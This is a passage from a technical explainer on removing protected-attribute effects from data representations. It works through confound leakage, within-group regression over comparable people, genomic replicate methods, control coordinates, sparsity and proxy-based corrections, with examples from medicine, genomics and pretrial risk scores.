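The four patients show how this happens in an extreme case, where the variable regressed out is the outcome itself. Their residuals are again −1 for Ann and Carl and 1 for Beth and Dan. A classifier trained on Beth and Carl learns that women have high values, so it labels Ann a man and Dan a woman. A classifier trained on Ann and Dan learns that women have low values and gets both Beth and Carl wrong. The regression gives the two sexes equal averages over all four people, so any difference between them in the training half must reverse in the test half.

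The effect is weaker when brain size replaces sex, but the mechanism is similar. Regression over the whole dataset pushes the correlations between features and outcome closer to zero than chance would. In simulations, the bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between x and the outcome. It disappeared when Snoek and colleagues estimated the slopes on the training folds only and applied them to the test fold. They also tried dropping people until brain size and sex were no longer significantly correlated, but this made performance look too good because it tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify. They conclude in the 2019 journal version that cross-validated regression is the only method they tested that appears to control for confounds properly.

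### Confound leakage

Regressing a variable out of features can also add information about it to features that had none, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage*. This problem affects nonlinear models, and carrying the slopes over from training data does not solve it.

Suppose one coordinate records whether a patient has a symptom, as 0 or 1, and 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men have it. Subtracting each group's mean turns the women's values into −0.3 and 0.7 and the men's into −0.4 and 0.6. Both groups now average zero, so a linear model detects no difference between them. But a decision tree, which splits data at thresholds, can now identify every patient's sex correctly, even though the original symptom values were a very poor guide to it.

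Hamdan and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each feature among people, which destroys any real relation to the outcome, and then applying the correction. To get the strongest possible effect, they used the outcome itself as the variable to remove. In data on a bank's customers, a small decision tree using the shuffled features predicted who would open a deposit account with an AUROC of 0.48 before the correction and 0.99 after it. When the features were not shuffled, the corrected versions had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, about as high as in He, Burghardt and Lerman's data. Such a high correlation is therefore not evidence that a correction is harmless.

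Across ten datasets, removing the outcome in this way improved the predictions of random forests on seven, decision trees on eight, neural networks on seven and nonlinear support vector machines on five. Linear models showed no sign of leakage.

Features with few distinct values are especially prone to leakage, but continuous features can also leak if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks. When two groups' distributions differ in shape, subtracting the group means can move one group's values into a gap in the other's, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. After the correction, a random forest explained 23 per cent of the variance in an unrelated outcome using 100 skewed random features, but none using normally distributed features.

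In a medical example with a more realistic x, a random forest used 6,016 speech measurements to classify 126 people as having attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or not, with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score, with slopes estimated on the training folds, raised the AUROC to 0.86. Regressing out depression alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the speech measurements were shuffled. Since depression scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, the model was apparently diagnosing ADHD from the depression information that the correction was supposed to remove. Estimating the slopes only on people without ADHD did not help, as the AUROC from shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

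Better predictions after correction do not prove leakage, because removing a nuisance can also uncover a real signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* nevertheless infers leakage from slightly better predictions of two cognitive test scores after regressing out sex, age and education. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) recommends checking for leakage with the shuffling test, but this test can miss some cases. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, leakage depended on how the feature was distributed at each value of x, and ordinary shuffling destroyed that pattern. Shuffling within each value of x revealed the leakage.

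Leakage does not depend on confounding between x and z, so a better estimate of A would not prevent it. For example, a defendant's count of earlier offences is always a whole number. If race is coded 0 or 1 and its estimated direct effect on the count is 0.37, subtracting that effect leaves one group with whole numbers and the other with fractions, which reveals each defendant's race.

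## Estimating the protected component within groups of comparable people

Whole-sample regression estimates A + BΓ rather than A. Algorithm 1, the central method of Bower and colleagues, estimates A by pooling many comparisons like the one between Beth and Carl, who are equally ill. Besides each person's representation and protected attribute, it needs a list of *comparable groups*, sets of people believed to share the same z. The algorithm has five steps:

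1. Choose the comparable groups. People who fit into no group can stay out.
2. Within each group, subtract the group's mean representation from each member's y and the group's mean protected attribute from each member's x.
3. Pool the centred data from all the groups.
4. Regress the centred y on the centred x by least squares. The slopes form the estimate Â.
5. Subtract Âx from everyone's representation, including the people who were in no group.

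The groups serve only to estimate A, so nobody has to decide which group a new person belongs to.

Of the four imaginary patients, only Beth and Carl form a comparable group. Their centred values are −0.5 and 0.5 for both sex and the coordinate, so the slope is 1, the direct effect of sex. Adding Ann and Dan, who are not equally ill, as a second pair would raise the pooled slope to 3, the same as in the whole-sample regression.

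### What centring removes

For person i in group g, with bars for group means, the model gives

y_i − ȳ_g = A(x_i − x̄_g) + B(z_i − z̄_g) + (e_i − ē_g).

If everyone in the group has the same z, then z_i equals z̄_g and the middle term is zero, so we don't need to know B or the shared value of z. One group can also be much sicker than another without affecting this, because subtracting each group's mean removes that group's level of severity.

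Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare siblings. In *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison and its relation to the cross-over design*, Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025) write the model with a separate constant for each family. Subtracting the family mean removes that constant, and with it the influence of anything the siblings share, such as their upbringing, even if nobody measured it. In debiasing, a group of comparable people corresponds to the family, and several known weaknesses of sibling studies carry over.

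### The bias and variance of the estimate

Let Ỹ, X̃, Z̃ and Ẽ hold the pooled, centred data, with one row per person. Then Ỹ = X̃Aᵀ + Z̃Bᵀ + Ẽ. Writing T for (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹, the least-squares estimate is

Âᵀ = TX̃ᵀỸ = Aᵀ + TX̃ᵀZ̃Bᵀ + TX̃ᵀẼ.

The matrix TX̃ᵀZ̃ contains the slopes from regressing centred z on centred x. Call its transpose Γ_w, the *within-group slope*. With x and z held fixed, the noise term averages to zero, so

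E[Â | x, z] = A + BΓ_w.

The last term determines the variance. With one protected attribute, the estimate for coordinate j has variance σ_j²/S, where σ_j² is the variance of that coordinate's noise and S is the sum of (x_i − x̄_g)² over everyone in the groups. In Proposition 3.1, Bower and colleagues combine these results to show that, given x and z, the error Âᵀ − Aᵀ is normal with mean TX̃ᵀZ̃Bᵀ, covariance T across protected attributes, and the noise covariance across coordinates. The noise must be normal for the error to be normal, but the mean and covariance formulas don't require it.

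The bias has the same form as in whole-sample regression, with Γ_w in place of Γ. Putting everyone in a single group gives the whole-sample regression. Random groups give about the same answer in a large sample, because z rises with x within them as it does overall. The table applies the formula to the earlier two-coordinate example, where A = (0.4, 0), B = (1, 0.5) and Γ = 0.5.

| Groups | Within-group slope of z on x | Estimate for y₁ | Estimate for y₂ |
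|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, or random groups | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Two groups, split at the median of z | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Groups whose members have nearly the same z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Groups whose members have exactly the same z | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The second row assumes that x and z are jointly normal. Even with a perfectly accurate label for above-median severity, grouping people by that label removes only 57 per cent of the bias, because each half still contains a wide range of severities. Dividing people into four equal groups by severity would reduce the slope to 0.09.

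### What makes a group useful

A group adds to S only if the protected attribute varies within it, so a group made up entirely of women adds nothing, however alike they are. A group of n people of whom a share p are men adds np(1 − p). A group of 100 people therefore adds 25 if 50 are men, but only 4.75 if 5 are.

If no group contains both sexes, the protected component cannot be estimated from the data. Bower and colleagues define T with a pseudoinverse, which returns Â = 0 in this case, so the algorithm runs normally but leaves every representation unchanged. Their statement that the estimate is unbiased when group members share z therefore also requires X̃ᵀX̃ to be invertible.

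The estimate also describes mixed groups better than others. Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, discuss the similar concern that a sibling comparison implicitly uses only families whose members differ. This is harmless under the linear model, because A is the same for everyone. But if sex affects the scans of severe cases more than those of mild cases, the estimate is weighted towards whichever severity has the more even mix of men and women, and step 5 applies it to all patients.

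Narrower groups usually reduce the bias, but dividing a group never raises S. Small groups lose more information because each group's mean has to be estimated from its own members. With random groups of size m, S is on average (m − 1)/m of its whole-sample value, so pairs lose half and groups of ten lose a tenth. Matching on z lowers S further because people with the same z tend to have similar x. In the two-coordinate example, the variance of x is 1 overall and 0.75 among people with the same z. With both effects, the variance of the estimate for n people and noise variance σ² is 2.67σ²/n for perfectly matched pairs and 1.48σ²/n for perfectly matched groups of ten.

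The same formula gives σ²/n for the whole sample, but this understates the variance of whole-sample regression because Proposition 3.1 holds everyone's z fixed. The part of z that x does not predict varies from sample to sample, which adds noise to a whole-sample regression. With this noise included, the variance for the first coordinate is (0.75 + σ²)/n, or 1.75/n if σ² is 1. Perfect groups of ten are then both less biased and more precise than the whole sample, while perfect pairs are less precise.

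Grouping can also make the bias worse. In *Sibling comparison designs* (2012), Frisell and colleagues showed that if siblings resemble each other less in the confounders than in the exposure under study, comparing them always gives a more biased estimate than ignoring the families. To see why, suppose x is a multiple of z plus a part unrelated to either pair member's z. Let r_z and r_x be the correlations between the two members' values of z and x. The within-pair slope is then

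Γ_w = Γ(1 − r_z)/(1 − r_x).

With r_z = 0.9 and r_x = 0.5, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as in the table's third row. With r_z = 0.5 and r_x = 0.8, it rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and the estimated effects are (1.65, 0.625), much further from (0.4, 0) than the whole-sample estimates. If x is age, this could happen when an analyst pairs patients from the same ward and the hospital assigns patients to wards more strictly by age than by severity.

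Errors in the recorded protected attribute also cause more bias within groups, as Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) found in *Familial confounding or measurement error?* by simulating sibling pairs. Random recording errors shrink the regression slope. Centring removes much of the real variation in x, because siblings are alike, but leaves the errors. When 40 per cent of the recorded variance was error and the siblings' recorded values had a correlation of 0.6, a true effect of 0.3 was estimated as zero, because all the recorded differences between siblings were errors. Such errors make Â too small, so part of the protected component stays in the representation.

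### Finding comparable people

Bower and colleagues suggest choosing groups whose members an algorithm should treat alike if it discriminates only by permissible attributes, which makes the choice partly a moral one. For word embeddings, they give the example of pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress" or "king" and "queen", which anyone who knows the language can see differ mainly in gender. People rarely come in such pairs, but for the criminal defendants, Bower and colleagues use later behaviour as a stand-in for z, grouping people by whether they reoffended and how serious the new charge was.

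Grouping people by an outcome works well only if the outcome reflects z in the same way for everyone. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease at a milder stage in men than in women. The diagnosed men are then less ill on average than the diagnosed women, so Γ_w may be negative, and the regression may underestimate the direct effect of sex on any coordinate that rises with severity.

Similarity in the representation itself is a poor basis for groups, and Bower and colleagues stress that they do not group people this way. In the four-patient model, where y = 1 + x + 2z, a man and a woman who both have a coordinate of 4 have severities of 1 and 1.5. If every group contained only people with the same y, all the centred coordinates would be zero, and so would the estimate of A. Biologists do sometimes group by the measurements. The method in *Removing unwanted variation with CytofRUV to integrate multiple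 CyTOF datasets* clusters cells by their protein levels and treats cells in the same cluster but different batches as comparable. This can work if cell types differ much more than batches do, but there is no guarantee that severity affects a scan more than sex does.

A wrong grouping is hard to detect because z is hidden. The residuals from the within-group regression have zero within-group covariance with x whether or not the groups are right. The earlier proof that A and BΓ are inseparable also applies here. Setting M = Γ_w gives a second set of parameters that produces the same data, with direct effect A + BΓ_w and permissible attribute z − Γ_w x. Under those parameters, the within-group slope is zero and the estimate is unbiased.

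Comparing the slopes from different groups can expose some errors. Beth and Carl give a slope of 1, and Ann and Dan give a slope of 5. If the data have no noise and the direct effect is constant, the two pairs cannot both consist of comparable people. But if the analyst pairs Ann with Carl and Beth with Dan, both slopes are 3 and the comparison exposes no error, even though each man is one unit sicker than the woman he is paired with.

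### Replicates and pseudo-replicates in genomics

Geneticists can create comparable groups by measuring the same tissue sample more than once. The biology z is then the same by construction, and any difference comes from the laboratory, the batch or noise. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* introduced RUV-III, which uses such replicates. Like Algorithm 1, it first subtracts the average of each set of replicates. But the unwanted factors x are usually unobserved in this setting, so a regression on x is impossible. RUV-III instead uses the main directions of variation in the centred measurements as estimates of the loadings A. It then estimates each sample's x from genes believed to be unaffected by the biology of interest, and subtracts the product of the two estimates.

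Nobody can scan the same patient as both a woman and a man, so the nearest equivalent is a *pseudo-replicate*. Molania, Foroutan and colleagues (2022) built pseudo-replicates for cancer data without true replicates in *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS*. They averaged the measurements of a few tumours of the same subtype from the same batch, then treated averages for the same subtype from different batches as replicates. For colon cancer, they distinguished 12 kinds of tumour by combining four molecular subtypes with three levels of a type of genetic instability. In the hospital example, this would mean comparing the average scan of men with that of women at each grade of severity.

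These data also show why x must vary within a group. Repeated measurements of one tumour sample have the same proportion of cancer cells, so they cannot help remove the effect of that proportion. Molania and colleagues instead compared the three purest and three least pure samples within each breast-cancer subtype. They also had 94 samples of normal breast tissue, which is more uniform than tumour tissue. But the laboratories had processed all 94 with the same one of the study's two chemical procedures, so these samples contained no information about the difference between the procedures.

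Molania and colleagues tested the effect of wrong groups by randomly shuffling 20 to 80 per cent of the subtype labels before building the pseudo-replicates. In rectal-cancer data, RUV-III still outperformed two standard corrections at removing technical differences and keeping the subtypes distinct. In breast-cancer data, it separated the subtypes slightly worse than the standard corrections once 60 per cent of the labels were shuffled. These results offer limited reassurance about debiasing, because the main subtypes were spread fairly evenly across batches, and even random groups cause little bias when Γ is close to zero. With strong confounding, shuffling labels would push the estimate towards A + BΓ.

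Jiang, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2023), in *Building A Theoretical Foundation for Combining Negative Controls and Replicates*, prove that RUV-III recovers the unwanted part of the data as the dataset grows. In the notation used here, the error in the estimate of Ax, measured by a matrix norm, becomes negligible relative to Ax itself. The main conditions are:

- the number of genes and the number of surplus replicate measurements both grow without limit
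- the unaffected genes remain a substantial share of all genes
- the loadings are random, with the same distribution for every gene, and the noise is independent
- the unwanted factors vary about as much within sets of replicates as they do overall

The analyst does not need to know the number of unwanted factors. Assuming too few leaves some unwanted variation behind, but under a mild further condition, assuming too many does no harm in the limit. In simulations where one eighth of the genes were unaffected, the relative error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. Another theorem extends the result to pseudo-replicates, provided the averages within each set share the same biology. As in Proposition 3.1, the guarantee assumes that the groups are correct.

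The choice of replicates also determines which variation RUV-III treats as unwanted. Jiang and colleagues analysed gene activity in three brain regions of ten people, measured by three laboratories. When they treated measurements of the same tissue sample as replicates, RUV-III removed the differences between laboratories, and the data clustered by brain region. They then treated all measurements from the same person as replicates and used a different set of unaffected genes. This also removed the differences between regions, and the data clustered by person. After this second correction, 24 of the 50 genes most strongly associated with sex were on the sex chromosomes, compared with 15 before any correction.

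A newer variant builds artificial replicates by resampling individual cells. Its central assumption is that differences between pseudo-samples with similar biology but different technical conditions are mainly unwanted, as Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025) state in *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They warn that poor use of these methods can remove biological information.

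### Learning a measure of similarity

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, use comparable groups for a different purpose. *Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly, which is only meaningful with a definition of "similar". Starting from the same factor model, they define the distance between two people with representations y and y′ as

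(y − y′)ᵀ(I − P_A)(y − y′),

where P_A projects onto the directions spanned by the columns of A. Two people whose representations differ only in Ax are then at distance zero.

Their first method, FACE, estimates these directions without observing x. Like Algorithm 1, it centres the representations within comparable groups, but then picks the k directions in which they vary most. This works if x causes most of the variation inside the groups. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated projection is at most b plus terms that vanish as the sample grows. Here b = 1/(R − 1), where R is the variance along the weakest protected direction divided by the largest variance that noise and leftover differences in z produce in any direction. If R is 11, b is 0.1, but if R is 2, b is 1 and the bound is useless, since two such projections can never differ by more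 than 1. The actual error can be smaller than the bound: if z did not vary within the groups, FACE would find the right directions in a large enough sample, even though noise keeps b above zero.

This theorem assumes that x and z are independent within the group. Algorithm 1 would then have no systematic bias, because chance differences in z average out when x is known. FACE can still misidentify a direction of severity as a direction of sex if severity varies too much, so leftover variation in z is a greater danger when the protected attribute is unobserved.

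The main test of FACE used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as the comparable group, on the grounds that tasks such as screening CVs should treat all names alike. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed 50 directions from the word embeddings, five of seven unwanted associations were no longer statistically significant. In one test, the effect size for European-American versus African-American names and pleasant words fell from 1.36 to 0.33, while the harmless association of flowers rather than insects with pleasant words fell only from 1.58 to 1.27. But the link between gendered words and mathematics or the arts remained significant. Names are a natural group for finding bias related to names, but they may not be enough to find every direction in which gender affects other words.

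The second method, EXPLORE, learns a distance from people's judgements of whether pairs are comparable. It fits the distance by maximum likelihood, assuming that a "yes" becomes less likely as the distance between the pair grows. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply large, uniform groups, because it then has lower variance, and EXPLORE when the judgements are noisy.

One test of EXPLORE used census data about 48,842 people and treated two people as comparable if they were of opposite sex and both earned more, or both earned less, than $50,000 a year. The learned distance was then used in SenSR, a training method from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). The typical gap between the sexes in true-positive rates was 0.065, compared with 0.179 for an ordinary model and 0.068 for SenSR with an earlier distance, so most of the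 improvement came from the training method. The grouping is also questionable, because if women need better qualifications than men to earn the same salary, men and women with equal incomes differ in a permissible attribute.

### The claim of greater efficiency

In their abstract, Bower and colleagues describe the method as "statistically more efficient than known approaches" when the protected attribute is observed. One estimator is more efficient than another if it has smaller variance for the same amount of data. The paper contains no theorem or experiment comparing variances, but the claim has some plausible support.

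Methods for word embeddings that do not observe x must infer the protected directions from y, which is a factor analysis problem. Observing x reduces this to an ordinary regression. If group members share z, and the noise is uncorrelated between people and has the same covariance for everyone, then by the Gauss–Markov theorem the regression estimate of A has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimate from the same grouped data. This holds even when the noise is correlated across coordinates, because every coordinate has the same predictor, x.

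Bower and colleagues also contrast their approach with a 2016 method by Lum and Johndrow, which estimates the whole conditional distribution of each feature. That is difficult with many features, whereas Algorithm 1 estimates only d × k slopes. However, Lum and Johndrow's method is designed to achieve demographic parity, which is not the aim of Algorithm 1. A lower variance would therefore show only that Algorithm 1 solves an easier problem, not that it solves the same problem more efficiently.

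The claim also depends on the groups, because Gauss–Markov applies only to unbiased estimators and Algorithm 1 is biased whenever BΓ_w is not zero. More data reduce the variance but not this bias, so in a large sample, a less precise method with better information about z would come closer to A.

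## Other information that can identify the protected component

Comparing people with the same z is one way to work out how much of A + BΓ belongs to A. An analyst who can't find such people may instead be able to use knowledge of particular coordinates, of how many coordinates x affects, or of z itself.

### Coordinates that the protected attribute does not affect

A *control coordinate* is one that x does not affect directly, so its entry in A is zero. Wang and colleagues use such coordinates in two steps:

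1. Regress y on x over the whole sample. The slopes estimate A + BΓ, and the residuals are Bw + e. Estimate B from how the residuals of different coordinates vary together.
2. For a control coordinate, the slope is just BΓ. Regress the controls' slopes on their rows of B to find Γ, then subtract BΓ from the slopes of the other coordinates, which leaves A.

In the two-coordinate example, the slopes are (0.9, 0.25) and B is (1, 0.5). If the analyst knows that x has no direct effect on y₂, then Γ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and A₁ = 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the correct value. We have to treat B as known because two coordinates are too few to estimate it.

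The residuals do not determine the scale of B, since doubling B and halving w gives the same data. But the scale doesn't matter, because the product BΓ is unchanged. With B = (2, 1), for example, the second step gives Γ = 0.25.

The controls must also respond to z. With several permissible attributes, there must be at least as many controls as attributes, and the controls' rows of B must have full rank so that they determine every entry of Γ. Gerard and Stephens give two examples from genetics. "Spike-ins", which are molecules that the laboratory adds to each sample, help to adjust for technical factors such as batch. They contain no information about a person's ancestry, because ancestry can't change what the laboratory added. "Housekeeping" genes, which carry out basic functions in most cells, help to adjust for both technical factors and biological factors such as ancestry.

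A small mistake about a control can cause a larger error in the estimate of A₁. If x actually has a direct effect of 0.1 on y₂, the slope of y₂ is 0.35, and the analyst infers that Γ is 0.7 and A₁ is 0.2, half its true value. The error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 because y₁ responds to z twice as strongly as y₂ does.

Noise in the controls grows in the same way. If B is known and the noise variance is σ² in every coordinate, the estimate of A₁ has variance 5σ²/n with one control like y₂ and 1.13σ²/n with 30. Wang and colleagues prove that as the sample, the number of coordinates and the number of controls all grow, the estimate becomes as precise as one from a regression with z observed. In their simulations with 5,000 coordinates and 30 controls, tests gave too many false positives unless they accounted for the extra noise from having few controls. With that correction, the error rate was correct,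 but the tests detected fewer real effects than a regression with z observed.

Bower and colleagues also describe "controls", but define them as coordinates that z does not affect, so their rows of B are zero. (Their verbal description is the reverse, that these coordinates vary only because of z.) Regressing such a coordinate on x estimates its entry of A without bias. But the coordinate provides no information about Γ, so it can't be used to correct the others. It is mainly useful when x has not been recorded, because it can then help to infer x, as in RUV-III.

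### Assuming that most direct effects are zero

Sometimes an analyst believes that x directly affects only a few coordinates but doesn't know which, a belief called a *sparsity* assumption. For one protected attribute, Wang and colleagues require A to have at most (d − s)/2 nonzero entries, rounded down, where s is a number such that any s rows of B have full rank. If there is one permissible attribute and it affects every coordinate, s is 1, so x must directly affect fewer than half of the coordinates. In that case, x can directly affect at most two of the six numbers describing a defendant.

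To see why this is enough, suppose two pairs, (A, Γ) and (A\*, Γ\*), both fit the data and satisfy the condition. Together, A and A\* have nonzero entries in at most d − s coordinates, so at least s coordinates are zero in both. On those coordinates BΓ = BΓ\*, and since these rows of B have full rank, Γ = Γ\*. It follows that A = A\*.

The two-coordinate example fails the condition because direct effects of (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.2) both fit the data, and each has one zero. Suppose we add a third coordinate, y₃ = z + e₃, whose slope on x is 0.5. If x had no direct effects, dividing each coordinate's slope by its entry of B would give Γ. The results are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Since the last two are equal, this suggests that Γ is 0.5 and that x directly affects only the first coordinate.

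With many noisy coordinates, *robust regression* does the same job. Writing c_j for the slope of coordinate j on x and σ_j for the standard deviation of its noise, the estimator chooses the Γ̂ that minimizes

Σ_j ρ((c_j − B_jΓ̂)/σ_j),

and then sets Â = c − BΓ̂. The function ρ grows more slowly than a square for large errors, so a few coordinates with large direct effects have little influence on Γ̂. Ordinary least squares would give Γ = 0.68 in the three-coordinate example and put A₁ at 0.22. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives the correct 0.5 and 0.4 if the noise variances are equal.

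Many small direct effects can also make the estimates less accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the average absolute direct effect per coordinate tends to zero as the sample and the number of coordinates grow. To show that the estimates are as precise as if z were observed, they require this average to shrink faster than 1/√n.

Sparsity is plausible for some genetic questions. When x is sex, for example, most of the genes it directly affects should be on the X or Y chromosome or related to them. Robust regression raised the number of sex-chromosome genes among the 100 most significant from 11 to 27 in a dataset of 84 samples, and from 20 to 31 in another of 31 samples. An earlier method using control genes had reached 28 and 31 on the same data.

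Wang and colleagues also offer a test of whether Γ is zero, which is valid if the controls are right or the sparsity assumption holds. The result can depend heavily on how many hidden factors the analyst assumes. On the 84 samples, the p-value was 0.74 with one factor and about 0.000001 with 25, the number that a cross-validation method selected.

### Why these assumptions are harder to defend for embeddings

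Biologists may have reasons to think that a treatment doesn't affect a particular gene, because a gene has a meaning outside the dataset. A coordinate of a learned vector has no such meaning, so an analyst would need separate evidence that sex has no direct effect on it.

The choice of axes is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply every vector by the same rotation matrix R, the distances between people stay the same, and a linear classifier with rotated weights makes the same predictions. But the loadings become RA and RB. Rotating the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees changes A from (0.4, 0) to (0.28, 0.28), so A is no longer sparse and there is no control coordinate. Rotation can also correlate noise that was independent across coordinates, which undermines the estimate of B.

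An analyst could instead specify a direction in which x has no direct effect, meaning a vector v with vᵀA = 0. This condition still makes sense after a rotation, but the analyst has to find and justify the direction. Within-group regression needs no such direction, and rotating the data rotates its estimate of A in the same way.

### Measured stand-ins for the permissible attribute

If someone has measured z, regressing y on x and z gives an unbiased estimate of A. Usually only a stand-in for z is available, such as a doctor's severity rating or a criminal record.

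Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, consider models used to set prices or determine eligibility. Such models are often barred from using race, gender or age, but other inputs, such as postcodes, can act as proxies for them. Their method removes these proxy effects without discarding the inputs. They illustrate it with data from an American programme that ranks unemployment insurance claimants by their potential for exhausting their benefits, to refer them to services that help them find work (Coffey Communications, *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 2007).

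Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the method to predicting whether defendants released before trial will miss a court date. They first regress the outcome (y) on race (x) and other recorded inputs, such as criminal history (z). When making predictions, they replace each person's race with the population average. This is the same as subtracting A(x − x̄) from the full prediction, so two people with the same z get the same score regardless of race.

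They illustrate this with 100 imaginary defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. Eighty per cent of the Black defendants and 30 per cent of the white defendants have a criminal record.

| Model | Coefficient on having a record | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race and record | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Leaves race out entirely | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
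| Uses race in the regression, then the average race for everyone | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Leaving race out raises the coefficient on a record from 0.541 to 0.707, because the record is then partly a proxy for race. The last model removes this increase. A gap of 0.27 remains because more of the Black defendants have a record, and the method treats that difference as permissible.

Yang and Dobbie used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, involving Black and white men who were released before trial. Black defendants missed a court date in 16 per cent of cases and white defendants in 10 per cent. Controlling for 11 inputs covering age, charges, criminal history, earlier missed court dates and county income reduced the gap to 3.5 percentage points. The regression therefore attributes 3.5 of the 6 points to the direct effect of race and the rest to the inputs that stand in for it.

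If a city released the half of these defendants with the lowest predicted risk, 63.6 per cent of those released would be Black under the model that uses race directly, 69.5 per cent if the model left race out, and 70.4 per cent with the correction. Most of the increase therefore comes from not using race directly. Yang and Dobbie estimate that the correction's extra 0.9 points would still have meant releasing about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city over the period.

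They do not claim that their regression coefficients are causal, since prediction doesn't require that. The 3.5 points might include permissible differences that the 11 inputs miss. The inputs and race together explain only 4.5 per cent of the variation in missed court dates. Much of the rest may be chance, but some may come from circumstances that the court did not record.

### What an imperfect stand-in leaves behind

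Suppose there is one permissible attribute, and its stand-in is q = z + u, where u is random error unrelated to everything else. After regressing x out of q, the residual is w + u. The best linear prediction of w from this residual multiplies it by

r = Var(w)/(Var(w) + Var(u)).

The best linear prediction of z from x and q is therefore (1 − r)Γx + rq. Substituting this into the equation for y shows that the coefficient on x is

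A + (1 − r)BΓ.

A stand-in removes all the bias when r = 1 and almost none when r is close to 0. In the two-coordinate example, Var(w) is 0.75. If the error variance is 0.25, the stand-in has a correlation of 0.89 with z, yet a quarter of the bias remains, and the estimates are (0.525, 0.0625) instead of (0.4, 0). If the error variance is 0.75, the correlation is 0.76, and half the bias remains. Stronger confounding increases the share of the bias that remains, because it leaves less variation in w for the stand-in to measure.

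The bias can also change direction if x affects the stand-in directly. Suppose q = z + δx + u, as when police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. The coefficient on x is then A + (1 − r)BΓ − rBδ. With δ = 0.5 and no random error, the estimates in the example are (−0.1, −0.25). The first has the wrong sign, so the correction would enlarge the direct effect on that coordinate.

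Yang and Dobbie suggest another method that partly addresses biased records. They estimate the coefficients using only white defendants, for whom the records may be more accurate, and apply them to everyone. This can give a better estimate of how much a true record matters, but it doesn't correct the records, so a Black defendant whose record is longer because of discriminatory policing still gets a higher predicted risk.

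A second stand-in can remove the bias caused by random error. Let q₁ and q₂ both equal z plus errors that are unrelated to each other and to everything else. After x is regressed out of all the variables, the covariance of y with q₂ is B Var(w), and the covariance of q₁ with q₂ is Var(w), so their ratio is B. Regressing q₁ on x gives Γ, and subtracting BΓ from the whole-sample slope gives A. q₁ acts as a control coordinate from outside the representation, so the method works however the embedding's axes are rotated. It fails if x directly affects q₁.

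| Strategy | What it needs | What breaks it | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable groups | Sets of people with the same z but different x | z still varies with x inside the groups | Partly: slopes from different groups should agree, but groups that share an error also agree |
| Control coordinates | Coordinates that respond to z but not directly to x, and an estimate of B | A direct effect on a control; controls that barely respond to z | Partly: with more controls than permissible attributes, all should imply the same Γ |
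| Sparsity | Direct effects on fewer than half of the coordinates (if one z affects them all), and an estimate of B | Direct effects on many coordinates; a rotation of the axes | Partly: most coordinates should imply the same Γ, but they can agree on a wrong value |
| Measured stand-ins | An accurate measurement of every permissible attribute | Random error, missing attributes, or a direct effect of x on the measurement | Not with one stand-in; a second can reveal random error, but not a bias that both share |

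## When the debiased representation is uncorrelated with the protected attribute

All these strategies subtract a term Cx from the representation, where C is a fixed d × k matrix. Whole-sample regression estimates C = A + BΓ, and within-group regression aims to estimate C = A. The factor model gives the covariance that remains for any choice of C.

### Overall and conditional covariance

Combining the model's two equations gives

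y − Cx = (A + BΓ − C)x + Bw + e.

Since w and e are uncorrelated with x, the overall covariance is

**Cov(y − Cx, x) = (A + BΓ − C) Var(x).**

For the conditional covariance, we hold z fixed and need only the equation for y:

y − Cx = (A − C)x + Bz + e.

Among people with the same z, Bz is a constant and e is unrelated to x, so

**Cov(y − Cx, x | z) = (A − C) Var(x | z).**

If both variances are invertible, the overall covariance is zero only when C = A + BΓ, and the conditional covariance is zero only when C = A. The same C can make both covariances zero only if BΓ = 0. Otherwise, no C can do so, even with more data or a better estimator.

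Var(x | z) is invertible only if the protected attribute varies among people with the same z. Of the four imaginary patients, only Beth and Carl are equally ill but differ in sex. At their severity the variance of sex is 0.25, so whole-sample regression, with C = 3, leaves a conditional covariance of (1 − 3) × 0.25 = −0.5. At Ann's and Dan's severities the variance is zero, so the conditional covariance is zero whatever C is. If no man and woman were equally ill, the conditional covariance would be zero at every severity, with or without a correction.

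The two formulas depend on different assumptions. The overall formula still holds if z depends nonlinearly on x, because Γ is a least-squares slope, which makes the remainder w uncorrelated with x. The conditional formula does not use the equation for z, but it requires the average of e to be the same for every value of x among people with the same z.

In the two-coordinate example, A = (0.4, 0), BΓ = (0.5, 0.25), Var(x) = 1 and Var(x | z) = 0.75.

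| Correction | C | Overall covariance | Conditional covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.25) | (0.3, 0) |
| Whole-sample regression | (0.9, 0.25) | (0, 0) | (−0.375, −0.1875) |
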